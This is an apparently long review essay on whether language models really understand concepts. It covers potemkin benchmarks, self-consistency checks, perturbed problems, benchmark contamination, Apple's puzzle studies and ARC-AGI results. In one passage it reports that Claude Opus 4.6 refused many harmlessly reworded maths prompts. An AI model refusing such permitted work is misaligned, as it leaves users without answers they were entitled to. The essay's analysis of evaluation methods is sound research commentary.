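An examiner could add the cherry blossom poem to the exam, but that wouldn't catch a model with the same problem about frogs. If models could misunderstand in every possible way, no short exam would work. A model that judged four of 20 poems correctly could judge the other 16 in 2^16, or 65,536, ways, only one of which is right. Real models are surely less arbitrary, so the size of the problem depends on which mistakes they make.

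Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone set is a valid test of models if F_l, the set of ways models might interpret a concept, is the same as F_h, the set for people. A weaker condition is enough, which is that models have no misunderstandings that people lack. Even a model with a misunderstanding that no person would have might fail the test. Differences between human and model errors are therefore a reason to doubt a test, but showing that it is inadequate requires a model that passes it and still misunderstands the concept.

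*CogBattery* (2026), which compares models with published human results on psychological tasks, provides some evidence of such differences. It explains that a model can show the same bias as people and still make different errors. It also found that models' stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones less well than people's does.

### The benchmark

In their first experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 11 psychological biases and 9 concepts from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and judged 94.2% of the models' 224 definitions correct.

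The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- **Classifying.** The model says whether an example is an instance of the concept. For the literary and game-theory concepts, half the examples were true instances. For the biases, the team used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority decided.
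- **Generating.** The model produces an example that meets extra constraints, such as a haiku about friendship that uses the word "shield", or a text that shows two biases and avoids a third.
- **Editing.** The model changes an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time, so the team doubled the classification rates to make 1 correspond to chance. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (One table in the conference version gives 0.44 for classifying, but the rates for the seven models average 0.55.)

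The 0.55 is easy to misread. It means that models misclassified about 27% of the examples. The other two rates are not doubled, so models really did fail about 40% of the generating and editing tasks. Averaging the seven models' results and undoing the doubling gives these error rates:

| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
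| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory was the easiest domain for classifying and by far the hardest for generating, while the biases were the other way round. A general inability to apply definitions wouldn't produce this pattern, so the difficulty must depend partly on the tasks themselves. In one game-theory task, the model had to fill a three-by-three table with numbers that were all different and produced a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake with the numbers. Similarly, some literary tasks banned adjectives or pronouns, and a model can break such a rule without misunderstanding the technique.

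Other failures are harder to excuse. A model from the French company Mistral correctly defined a slant rhyme as words that sound similar but do not fully rhyme, but gave "glow" and "leather" as an example. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme.

One definition is a weak keystone, and Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated stricter ones, which required a model to define the concept and classify up to four examples correctly. They then checked whether the model classified ten more examples correctly. The share of cases in which it got all ten right rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four examples, which they call a modest gain. But a model that was right 91% of the time would get all ten right only about 39% of the time, so the stricter keystones may have selected models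 that were fairly good at using the concept.

### Models as judges of their own answers

A model that misuses a concept might have a wrong but stable idea of it, like Ann with her 5-8-5 haiku, or no stable idea. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five true and five false examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own examples in a separate conversation and asked whether each one was an instance of the concept.

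The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average. The team doubled these rates too, so it reports the average as an incoherence score of 0.22. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and the reasoning model o3-mini in fewer than 2%. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no more consistent than chance, contradicting itself about half the time.

These results don't fit the formal definition perfectly, because a model that gives opposite verdicts on the same example doesn't have a single interpretation f. But they show that some of the errors are unlike Ann's.

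A consistent model is not necessarily accurate. Qwen2-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, misclassified more examples than any other model in the first experiment but contradicted itself only about 6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the second most inconsistent model but had the lowest error rates for generating and editing.

The second automated check began with an MMLU question that the model had answered correctly. The model wrote five new questions about the same concept, answered them, and produced a version of each answer with a subtle error. It then graded the answers, and was supposed to accept the originals and reject the altered versions. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but rejected that answer when grading it.

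The models' grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, a scaled rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on mistakes, because a disagreement means the model made a mistake either in answering or in grading, and the check misses wrong answers that the grader accepts. But the rate isn't necessarily a lower bound on misunderstandings. They instructed the grader to accept an answer only if all the reasoning was correct, so a slip in arithmetic could cause a disagreement, as could an ambiguity in the questions, which the model had written itself.

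*RefusalBench* (2025) gives another reason for caution about self-grading. It found that models often rated their own output more favourably than other models did, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 graded its own output more strictly, passing 75.7% of it on one dataset, while other models passed 97.3%. When a model's grade disagrees with its answer, the reason may therefore be partly how strictly it grades.

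### Ambiguous items and missing human scores

Some of the test items are ambiguous, including a few that Mancoridis and colleagues selected to show mistakes people wouldn't normally make. In one, the model had to say what could follow "Further" to make an anapest (two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one). The expected answer was presumably "more", since "furthermore" can have its main stress at the end. The model answered "than before". "Further than before" is too long to be an anapest, but "than before" is one by itself, and a person could easily read the question that way.

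In another item, the model had to write a line showing the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much others notice you. It wrote that the speaker feels all eyes are on her even though she knows they probably aren't. This counted as a failure, presumably because she knows she is overestimating, but psychologists could reasonably disagree with that grading.

Unreliable labels probably explain only a small part of the error rate. If each psychologist judged independently and was right 80% of the time, the majority of three would be right about 90% of the time. A model with perfect judgement would then disagree with the labels in about 10% of cases, but the models disagreed in 35%. The comparison was also uneven, because the psychologists could see the definition of each bias while they judged, whereas the question to the models only named the concept.

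A more serious problem is that people, too, can define concepts they can't apply. A student can memorise that in a Nash equilibrium no player gains by changing strategy alone, and still fail to construct a game whose equilibrium has specified probabilities. If that is common, a definition isn't a keystone, because some human interpretation in F_h agrees with the correct one, f\*, on the definition but differs from it elsewhere. A model that failed in the same way would then not have produced a potemkin in the paper's sense.

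Human scores on the same tasks would show how common this is, but the team didn't collect any, and nobody else appears to have published them. The team's evidence that people would do better consists of selected examples.

Only one of the seven models in the first experiment, DeepSeek-R1, was a reasoning model, and its results were mixed. It misclassified about 9% of the game-theory examples, compared with 24% for DeepSeek-V3 from the same company, but it failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36%. The reasoning models contradicted themselves less than most of the others, but they did no better on the check based on MMLU. One weak result from early 2025 doesn't show how much models would improve with more training in reasoning.

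### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have rerun the potemkin benchmark on models from late 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute comes from Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, who tested whether ten models agreed with themselves about 491 concepts. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The measure of agreement is

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

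so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

When models judged their own examples of a concept, agreement was 0.89 for valid examples and 0.67 for invalid ones. For yes-or-no judgements, the 2025 incoherence score is 1 minus adjusted agreement. Averaged over valid and invalid examples, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 would each score roughly 0.2, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025. Newer models from the same two companies therefore look much more coherent, although some of the gap may come from differences in the concepts and prompts.

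GPT-5.2 did worse on a different test. Mancoridis and Hitzig asked each model to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the new question. GPT-5.2's adjusted agreement was 0.13 (standard error 0.16), which is not clearly better than chance.

They also found that the more consistent models were more likely to repeat clinical mistakes that doctors had identified, even after accounting for benchmark scores. With only ten models, the pattern could be a coincidence, but it is further evidence that a model can be consistent because it makes the same mistake each time.

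Newer models seem good at applying a definition supplied in the prompt. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) used 1,244 items in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning, and found that GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra rarely had trouble applying a definition they had been given. In its contract tests, a model could answer a question wrongly without the contract's definition and correctly with it. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) found that models generally followed a definition in the prompt even when it conflicted with what they had learned in training.

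These results make it less likely that models are unable to apply definitions. Some of the failures in 2025 may have happened because the model could state a definition but didn't use it when asked about an example. That would still be a weakness, since someone who understands sunk costs can recognise one without first being read the definition.

A similar gap appears in tests of theory of mind. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, a Llama model recognised people's mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted or judged their behaviour only 27.5% of the time. On a second benchmark the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at applying its knowledge. Questioning the models differently closed part of the gap, so they had some knowledge they weren't using. Because the gap varies so much between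 benchmarks, a single potemkin rate for language models wouldn't mean much.

### Producing and judging

Most people can recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that generative models may be better at writing a good summary than at recognising one, because developers train them to produce expert-like text, and training rewards understanding only where it helps them do so.

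The study compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with crowdworkers on 13 datasets of dialogue, reading, summarising and common sense. On ten of them, at least one model wrote better answers than people but was worse at picking the right answer from a list. Both models did so on seven. On one dataset, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the wrong options were far off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people's accuracy stayed high.

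The models also often gave wrong answers to questions about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design. People answered questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. The researchers assumed that people would do even better on their own writing, but didn't test this.

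Later results are mixed. *UQ* (2025) found that on hard questions, models' ability to check answers grows faster than their ability to produce them, although the pattern was noisier in some of its tests. Whether a model looks better at checking answers than at producing them also depends on which wrong answers it has to reject. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives the example of a question about France's capital, where "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London".

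Recent systems still show a gap between the two abilities. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) reports that even frontier models may assign a high probability to an answer and then judge it incorrect. Its training method raised the correlation between these probabilities and judgments by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method. However, a model's agreement with itself is weaker evidence of understanding when developers have trained it to agree.

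### What would count for or against deep understanding

Potemkins are evidence against deep understanding only if people who define a concept equally well fail the same tasks much less often under the same conditions. If people misclassified 3% of the examples, the models' 27% would be strong evidence that a correct definition is a weaker sign of understanding in a model than in a person, but if people misclassified 25%, it would show almost nothing. The models would also have to keep making these errors when the items are unambiguous and require no difficult arithmetic, and when the definition is in the prompt.

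Passing a test on an invented concept could count in a model's favour. The concept might be a verse form in which each line has one syllable fewer than the line before and starts with the last letter of that line. The model would have to explain the rule, recognise examples, write its own and repair faulty ones, and a program or a person would check the results. Because the form is new, the model would have no existing examples to draw on. This would test several marks of understanding at once, but only for a simple rule.

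Deep understanding also requires knowing how concepts depend on one another, which can be tested with game theory. A strategy is strictly dominant if it is better for a player than every alternative, whatever the other player does. If both players have a strictly dominant strategy, those two strategies form the game's only Nash equilibrium. A model could define both concepts correctly, identify the dominant strategies in a game and then name a different pair as the equilibrium. Because the potemkin benchmark scores each concept separately, it would count the wrong equilibrium as one ordinary error.

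## Altered and unfamiliar problems

One new question exposed the statistics student who had practised only question 4, and researchers test language models in much the same way. They take a problem a model can solve and change it so that a memorised answer no longer helps but the right principle still works. Then they compare the model's scores on the two versions.

What a lower score means depends on what they changed. Take her friend's question about making the range of his survey half as wide.

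Some changes affect only a problem's surface details. For example, a question about how many people a poll must survey to halve its margin of error might be rewritten to ask about the weights of fish instead of people's opinions. The answer is still four times as many, and anyone who knows the square-root rule should find both versions equally easy, so a drop in a model's accuracy suggests that it relied on the original wording.

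A change of premise alters a fact that affects the answer. In this example, the friend plans to get four times as many answers by asking the same people four times. Repeated answers from the same people add little information, so the familiar reply is wrong. A model that gives it anyway has answered the usual question instead, though it may still know the rule.

One way to make a problem harder is to add steps while keeping the principle the same, for example by asking the model to combine twelve surveys of different sizes. People also make more mistakes on longer problems, so a drop in accuracy is evidence against a model's understanding only if it is larger than the extra steps would explain.

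Small drops can also be due to chance. A model that gets 90 out of 100 questions right could easily get 87 on another 100 that are just as hard.

### New names, numbers and wording

GSM8K is a benchmark of primary-school word problems. GSM-Symbolic, a study by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned 100 of its questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models tested did consistently worse on these 5,000 questions than on the originals, and the team suggested that the models' logical reasoning was limited.

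Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models and questioned the conclusion. Fifty versions of one question do not provide 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that struggles with one version will probably struggle with the others. For each model, they therefore fitted an equation that allows every template its own difficulty:

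log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × V + c × γ.

Here, a depends on the template, and V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. γ measures how large the numbers in the question are by summing their base-10 logarithms, so a question containing 5, 20 and 300 has a γ of about 4.5. A negative b means the new versions are harder for the model.

With γ left out, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new questions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the result in half of the remaining cases. Mirzadeh's team had apparently changed the difficulty of the questions as well as their surface details.

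Eight is still far more than the one false alarm expected from 20 tests, so some of these models probably did depend on familiar questions. With only 100 templates, the test could also have missed small effects in the others. But the models were mostly small ones from 2023 and 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current systems.

Newer studies test more kinds of surface change. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) grades paraphrases, misspellings and layout changes by severity. Its principle is that a model reasoning about the content should give the same answer however heavily the problem is reworded.

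In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tried much stranger changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. They reversed the word order, wrote the text back and forth across a grid, or put "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Each prompt explained how to undo the change. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%, but it refused to answer many of the altered prompts, and refusals are weak evidence about mathematical ability. The accuracy of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, fell by up to 54% on average.

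Some of these models may have failed to decode the text, so the team also ran a test without any decoding, putting several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. The open-weight models still did worse as the number of earlier problems grew, while the frontier models held up better. The weaker models' own working on earlier problems seems to have interfered with problems they could otherwise solve.

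Other tests from 2026 found large drops in the performance of particular frontier models. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested how well models predict the output of short computer programs before and after changes that preserve the program's behaviour, such as renaming variables.

| Model | Original programs | Renamed variables | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
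| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 87.9% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same score on the original programs, so that score did not predict how differently they would handle the altered ones. GPT-5.2's score fell by more than 23 points, which is evidence against understanding, since a programmer who can follow a program can also follow it with different names. But Gemini 3 Pro's score hardly fell, so this isn't a weakness of language models in general.

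*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that simulated typing errors also lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 percentage points when it reasoned before answering, the largest drop of any frontier system tested. The paper attributes this to the way models split text into tokens. A misspelled word can produce quite different tokens, so the change may be much bigger for the model than it looks to a reader.

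The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's success rate on one olympiad problem fell from 100% to 60% after a rewording, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro's on another fell from 60% to 30% after someone added typos. The organisers picked these problems to illustrate large drops, so the examples show that such drops happen but not how often.

### Removing the right answer

People taking a multiple-choice exam can normally assume that the right answer is listed. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. In one example, the replaced answer was "Reassurance", and the details about the patient stayed the same.

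| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

Three other models, none of them reasoning models, lost 26 to 37 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons about the patient should do equally well on both versions, and that the drops suggest the models rely on familiar patterns.

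Another possible explanation is that models pick whichever option seems least wrong, as *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes. Such a model could be able to identify reassurance as what the patient needs, but choose the next best treatment because reassurance isn't listed. That would be a bad habit in a doctor, but it is different from being unable to identify what the patient needs.

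Later training can largely remove the habit. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), accuracy fell from 63.2% to 28.5% when "None of the above" replaced the correct answers. After fine-tuning, it rose to 57.7%, recovering about 84% of the loss. The models evidently had much of the relevant knowledge already, although the fine-tuning may have helped only with this type of question.

The medical study did not give the altered questions to doctors, so it is unclear how many of them would have been misled too. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) made the same substitution throughout an exam but did not test people on it, because they would soon notice that the answer was always "None of the above". The models saw each question separately, so this pattern couldn't help them. Mixing altered and ordinary questions would remove the pattern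 and allow a fair comparison with people.

The six medical models are now old, and reasoning models already did better than the rest in 2025. But GPT-5.2's trouble with its own "none of the above" questions suggests that newer models may still have some of this weakness.

### Longer puzzles

The best-known test of added difficulty is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

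The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 samples per model at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, models without extended reasoning matched or outperformed the reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at around 7 or 8 disks. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, the models also started to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

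Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills, but a steady rate of small slips would produce much of the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1 solved the 8-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts. If each of the 255 moves carried the same risk of a fatal error, that risk would be about 0.7%, since 0.9933^255 is roughly 0.18. The same risk implies success in 81% of attempts with 5 disks but only 3% with 9. In 25 attempts, a 3% success rate is hard to tell from zero. Slips would also explain why giving the models the method didn't help, since instructions do little for a player who already knows what to do but keeps slipping.

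Slips don't explain all of the models' failures. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. With a 0.7% risk of a slip on each move, they should have succeeded about 93% of the time.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. Its first objection was to the output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a model that can write 64,000 tokens has room for 12 or 13 disks at most. But the models failed at about 8 disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that the models chose to cut their answers short, citing one that stopped "to avoid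 making this too long". Apple's team replied that with 8 disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, which abbreviating the answer would not explain.

Lawsen's second complaint was clearly right. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and Apple had counted the models' answers to those puzzles as failures. The revised paper leaves those cases out but keeps its conclusion because the models were already failing on solvable puzzles with three pairs.

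The third complaint concerned the form of the answer. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, although the trials were too few for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data and that they wanted to see whether models could carry out the steps themselves. They compared a model that uses code to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam.

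Each side has a point, because reciting a textbook program and making 255 moves without a mistake are both weak evidence of understanding. A person who understands the puzzle perfectly could still lose track on move 90.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for only a few moves at a time so that output limits could not cause a failure, but the model still failed with about 8 or more disks. Two copies working together did even worse, often making legal moves back and forth without progress.

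River Crossing results were very different once the team used only solvable versions. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs when the boat held only three. The larger puzzle is easier because it has a simple strategy. One pair stays in the boat and ferries the other 99 pairs over one by one, which takes 197 crossings and never separates anyone from their agent. No such routine works with a boat for three, so the solver has to plan carefully. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how much understanding a puzzle requires.

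### The same question with models from 2026

No one appears to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on the frontier models of 2026. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) reports a different test that raises the same issue. A model has to reconstruct a random hidden formula one term at a time, where each new term depends on three of twelve yes-or-no variables. The prompt contains the terms found so far and 32 new examples. The model has to remove the effect of the known terms from each example and work out which three variables explain what is left. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

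The number of known terms sets how long the calculation is. These are the numbers of correct answers:

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

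(Another four of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts with code ended in server errors.)

Both models collapsed without code, much as the models of 2025 did on Apple's puzzles, but not when they could use it. With 255 known terms and 32 examples, there are up to 8,160 small checks to make, and few people would do them all by hand without a mistake.

Koplow and colleagues also checked what the code contributed. They let two smaller models solve one step with a program, then stopped them from running code on the next. The models could still see the program and could revise their answers three times, but their accuracy fell to almost zero because they needed a computer to carry out the calculation.

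This is better evidence about understanding than Lawsen's program for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues themselves say that tool use is informative when no known program solves the problem and the model has to work one out. The hidden formulas are random, so a model cannot have memorised the answers, though the task resembles standard exercises in logic. A model that writes a correct program for the task has at least identified the necessary steps and how they fit together.

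### Contamination and the SWE-bench Verified audit

An altered question is useful partly because the original may have been in a model's training data. Shojaee and colleagues noted that models did worse on the 2025 AIME exam than on the 2024 one, although people did better on it, which suggests that it was easier. One explanation is that more of the 2024 exam was in the models' training data.

SWE-bench Verified shows how badly leaked solutions can compromise a benchmark. It consists of 500 bugs reported in real open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check its fix. Because the software is public, the original programmers' fixes are public too.

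OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct repairs. These faulty problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate. OpenAI said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

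Leaks raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two do not simply cancel out, because a faulty test can favour a model that has memorised the answer over one that understands the problem. Suppose a hidden test accepts only a repair that gives a new function a particular name, and that name is not in the problem description. A model that has memorised the original repair will use the right name and pass, while one that understands the fault will probably choose another name and fail.

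A model that failed those 82 problems from the audit and solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so there may have been little room left for honest improvement.

New test questions avoid the problem of leaks into training data, at least for a while. Keller and Eisenmann describe how GPT-4 matched or beat people on published tests of theory of mind, which its training data probably included. When other researchers wrote a new set of tests, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a medical benchmark that researchers can regenerate whenever they need new questions, and uses it to test six frontier models in a round robin.

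### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, a software engineer, created ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether AI systems can handle unfamiliar tasks. Each task has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples. Official scores are based on private tasks, so memorising the public ones isn't enough.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. Each task shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must produce the missing "after" grid of a new pair. In one kind of task, a key at the top of the grid shows several small shapes in different colours, and below it are larger grey shapes with various outlines. The solver has to realise, without being told, that the number of holes in a shape determines its colour, and then colour the grey shapes to match the key.

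ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. In one, the player steers a block through a maze. A symbol at the edge of the screen changes when the block touches certain tiles, and the exit opens only when that symbol matches the one on the exit. The player has to discover all of this, including the goal, by trying things out. Models are scored on how few actions they need compared with people, so a model that gets through a level by long trial and error earns little credit.

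Scores on both versions rose very quickly. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gave 3.0% as the best result by a model in May 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. People can solve all the games in the third version, but the best score by a model at launch was 0.50%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark.

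| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on the third version because the ARC Prize Foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and manages the record of what has happened. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which the foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) works the same way for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% with the other harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the record. OpenAI says that this harness changes two settings to reflect real use better and that neither change specifically targets the benchmark.

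Good records matter in these games because a player who forgets which tile changed the symbol wastes actions finding out again. Both results come from the same model on the same day, so the 37-point difference isn't progress over time. It suggests that much of what the model lost under the Standard harness came from how the harness handled the model's history rather than from an inability to work out the rules.

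The 99.9% score shows what the model can do with OpenAI's software around it, but the 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies. OpenAI's launch page lists the 99.9% next to Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 did not have OpenAI's software and might also do better with features from its own developer.

### Intended rules and shortcuts

A correct grid doesn't prove that the solver found the intended rule. If the rule is to keep the highest shape in the grid, and the highest shape is also the largest in every example, a solver that keeps the largest shape will be right until a grid's highest shape isn't its largest. Models often receive the grids as text with a digit for each colour, so they can also use odder rules, such as keeping the shape with the highest digit.

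ConceptARC, a set of simpler tasks in the same style, makes such shortcuts easier to detect. It groups its tasks by concept, such as "inside" or "above", so researchers can see whether a solver applies the same idea in several settings. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. Given the grids as text, some models produced as many correct grids as people did, but their rules captured the intended concept much less often and frequently relied on surface features.

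When given the grids as pictures, the models got far fewer right, but they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it, somewhat like the potemkins in the definition tests. Accuracy alone would underestimate the models here, whereas it would overestimate them in the first case.

A stated rule isn't a perfect guide either, because a model may describe a rule it didn't use. These models were also from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's scores don't show whether it relies on shortcuts more or less than they did. Shortcuts are probably harder to use in ARC-AGI-3, where a wrong idea about the game soon leads to a move that doesn't work.

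### Two readings of the rise

On an optimistic reading, models are getting better at unfamiliar tasks in general, and each version of ARC-AGI has measured part of that improvement. A sceptic would say that each version measures transfer only until developers start to train for it. Developers can make an unfamiliar kind of problem familiar to a model by writing thousands of similar tasks and rewarding correct answers, without seeing the private questions.

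GPT-5.6 Sol's scores support the sceptical reading. It scored 92.5% on the second version and 7.8% on the third. If the second version had measured a general ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, the model should have scored much higher on the third. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on the second version but almost four times as high on the third, so the second version didn't predict which of the two models would do better on the third.

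However, the third version differs from the second not only in being unfamiliar but also in requiring exploration, a good memory for a long series of events, and few wasted moves. A model could have become much better at inferring unfamiliar rules and still score badly because it wastes moves. The effect of the harness on GPT-6 Astra shows how much such factors can matter.

The best score on the third version rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. Improvement this fast could reflect better general ability, training aimed at the test, or both. For example, training a model on thousands of varied games might teach it to explore and test its guesses, which would also be useful elsewhere. Such training is a problem for the test only if the gains don't carry over to other tasks.

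A new kind of task that nobody had trained for would help to decide between the optimistic and sceptical readings. A high first score from GPT-6 Astra would be good evidence for the optimistic reading, while a score near zero, like those of earlier models on the second and third versions, would strengthen the sceptical one. The most relevant results are those of models released before each test, and so far their first scores have been very low.

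### The charge of moving the goalposts

Optimists complain that when language models pass a test critics said they could not pass, the critics produce a harder one. If this can go on forever, no result could ever count in the models' favour.

The complaint is fair when a critic changes the standard after seeing the result. If a critic said in May 2025 that a score of 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 proved that language models cannot adapt to new tasks, they have to count the later score of 95.0% as evidence against that view. To blame the higher score on shortcuts, the critic needs evidence of them, such as the rules Beger and colleagues collected, or a large drop in score after a change that shouldn't matter.

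Replacing a test is different from changing the standard. Schools write new exams every year because students may already know last year's questions, and nobody says this changes the standard. AI developers also replace tests. OpenAI, for example, abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which its own models had done well. A new test is fair if it measures the same ability as the old one, ordinary people or suitable experts can pass it, and its designers say in advance what a pass would show.

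ARC-AGI does fairly well by that standard, because each version keeps the original aim of setting tasks that people can solve and that require inferring unfamiliar rules. But the change from grids to games in the third version added new demands, so a critic who treats a low score on it as a failure of reasoning alone has changed the standard slightly.

Optimists can also change the standard after the fact. A company does this when it chooses which harness to report, or when it compares answers a model produced using code with a human score achieved without it.

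## Evidence from inside the models

A table of sums and a program that adds give the same answers for every sum in the table, but anyone who inspects them can see which is which. Language models are harder to inspect because training sets their weights and nobody writes down what each weight does. But researchers can record every number in a model while it runs, change any of them and run it again, which they can't do with a person's brain. This lets them check whether the model reached its answers by a general rule or by many narrow ones.

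### Reading a representation and changing it

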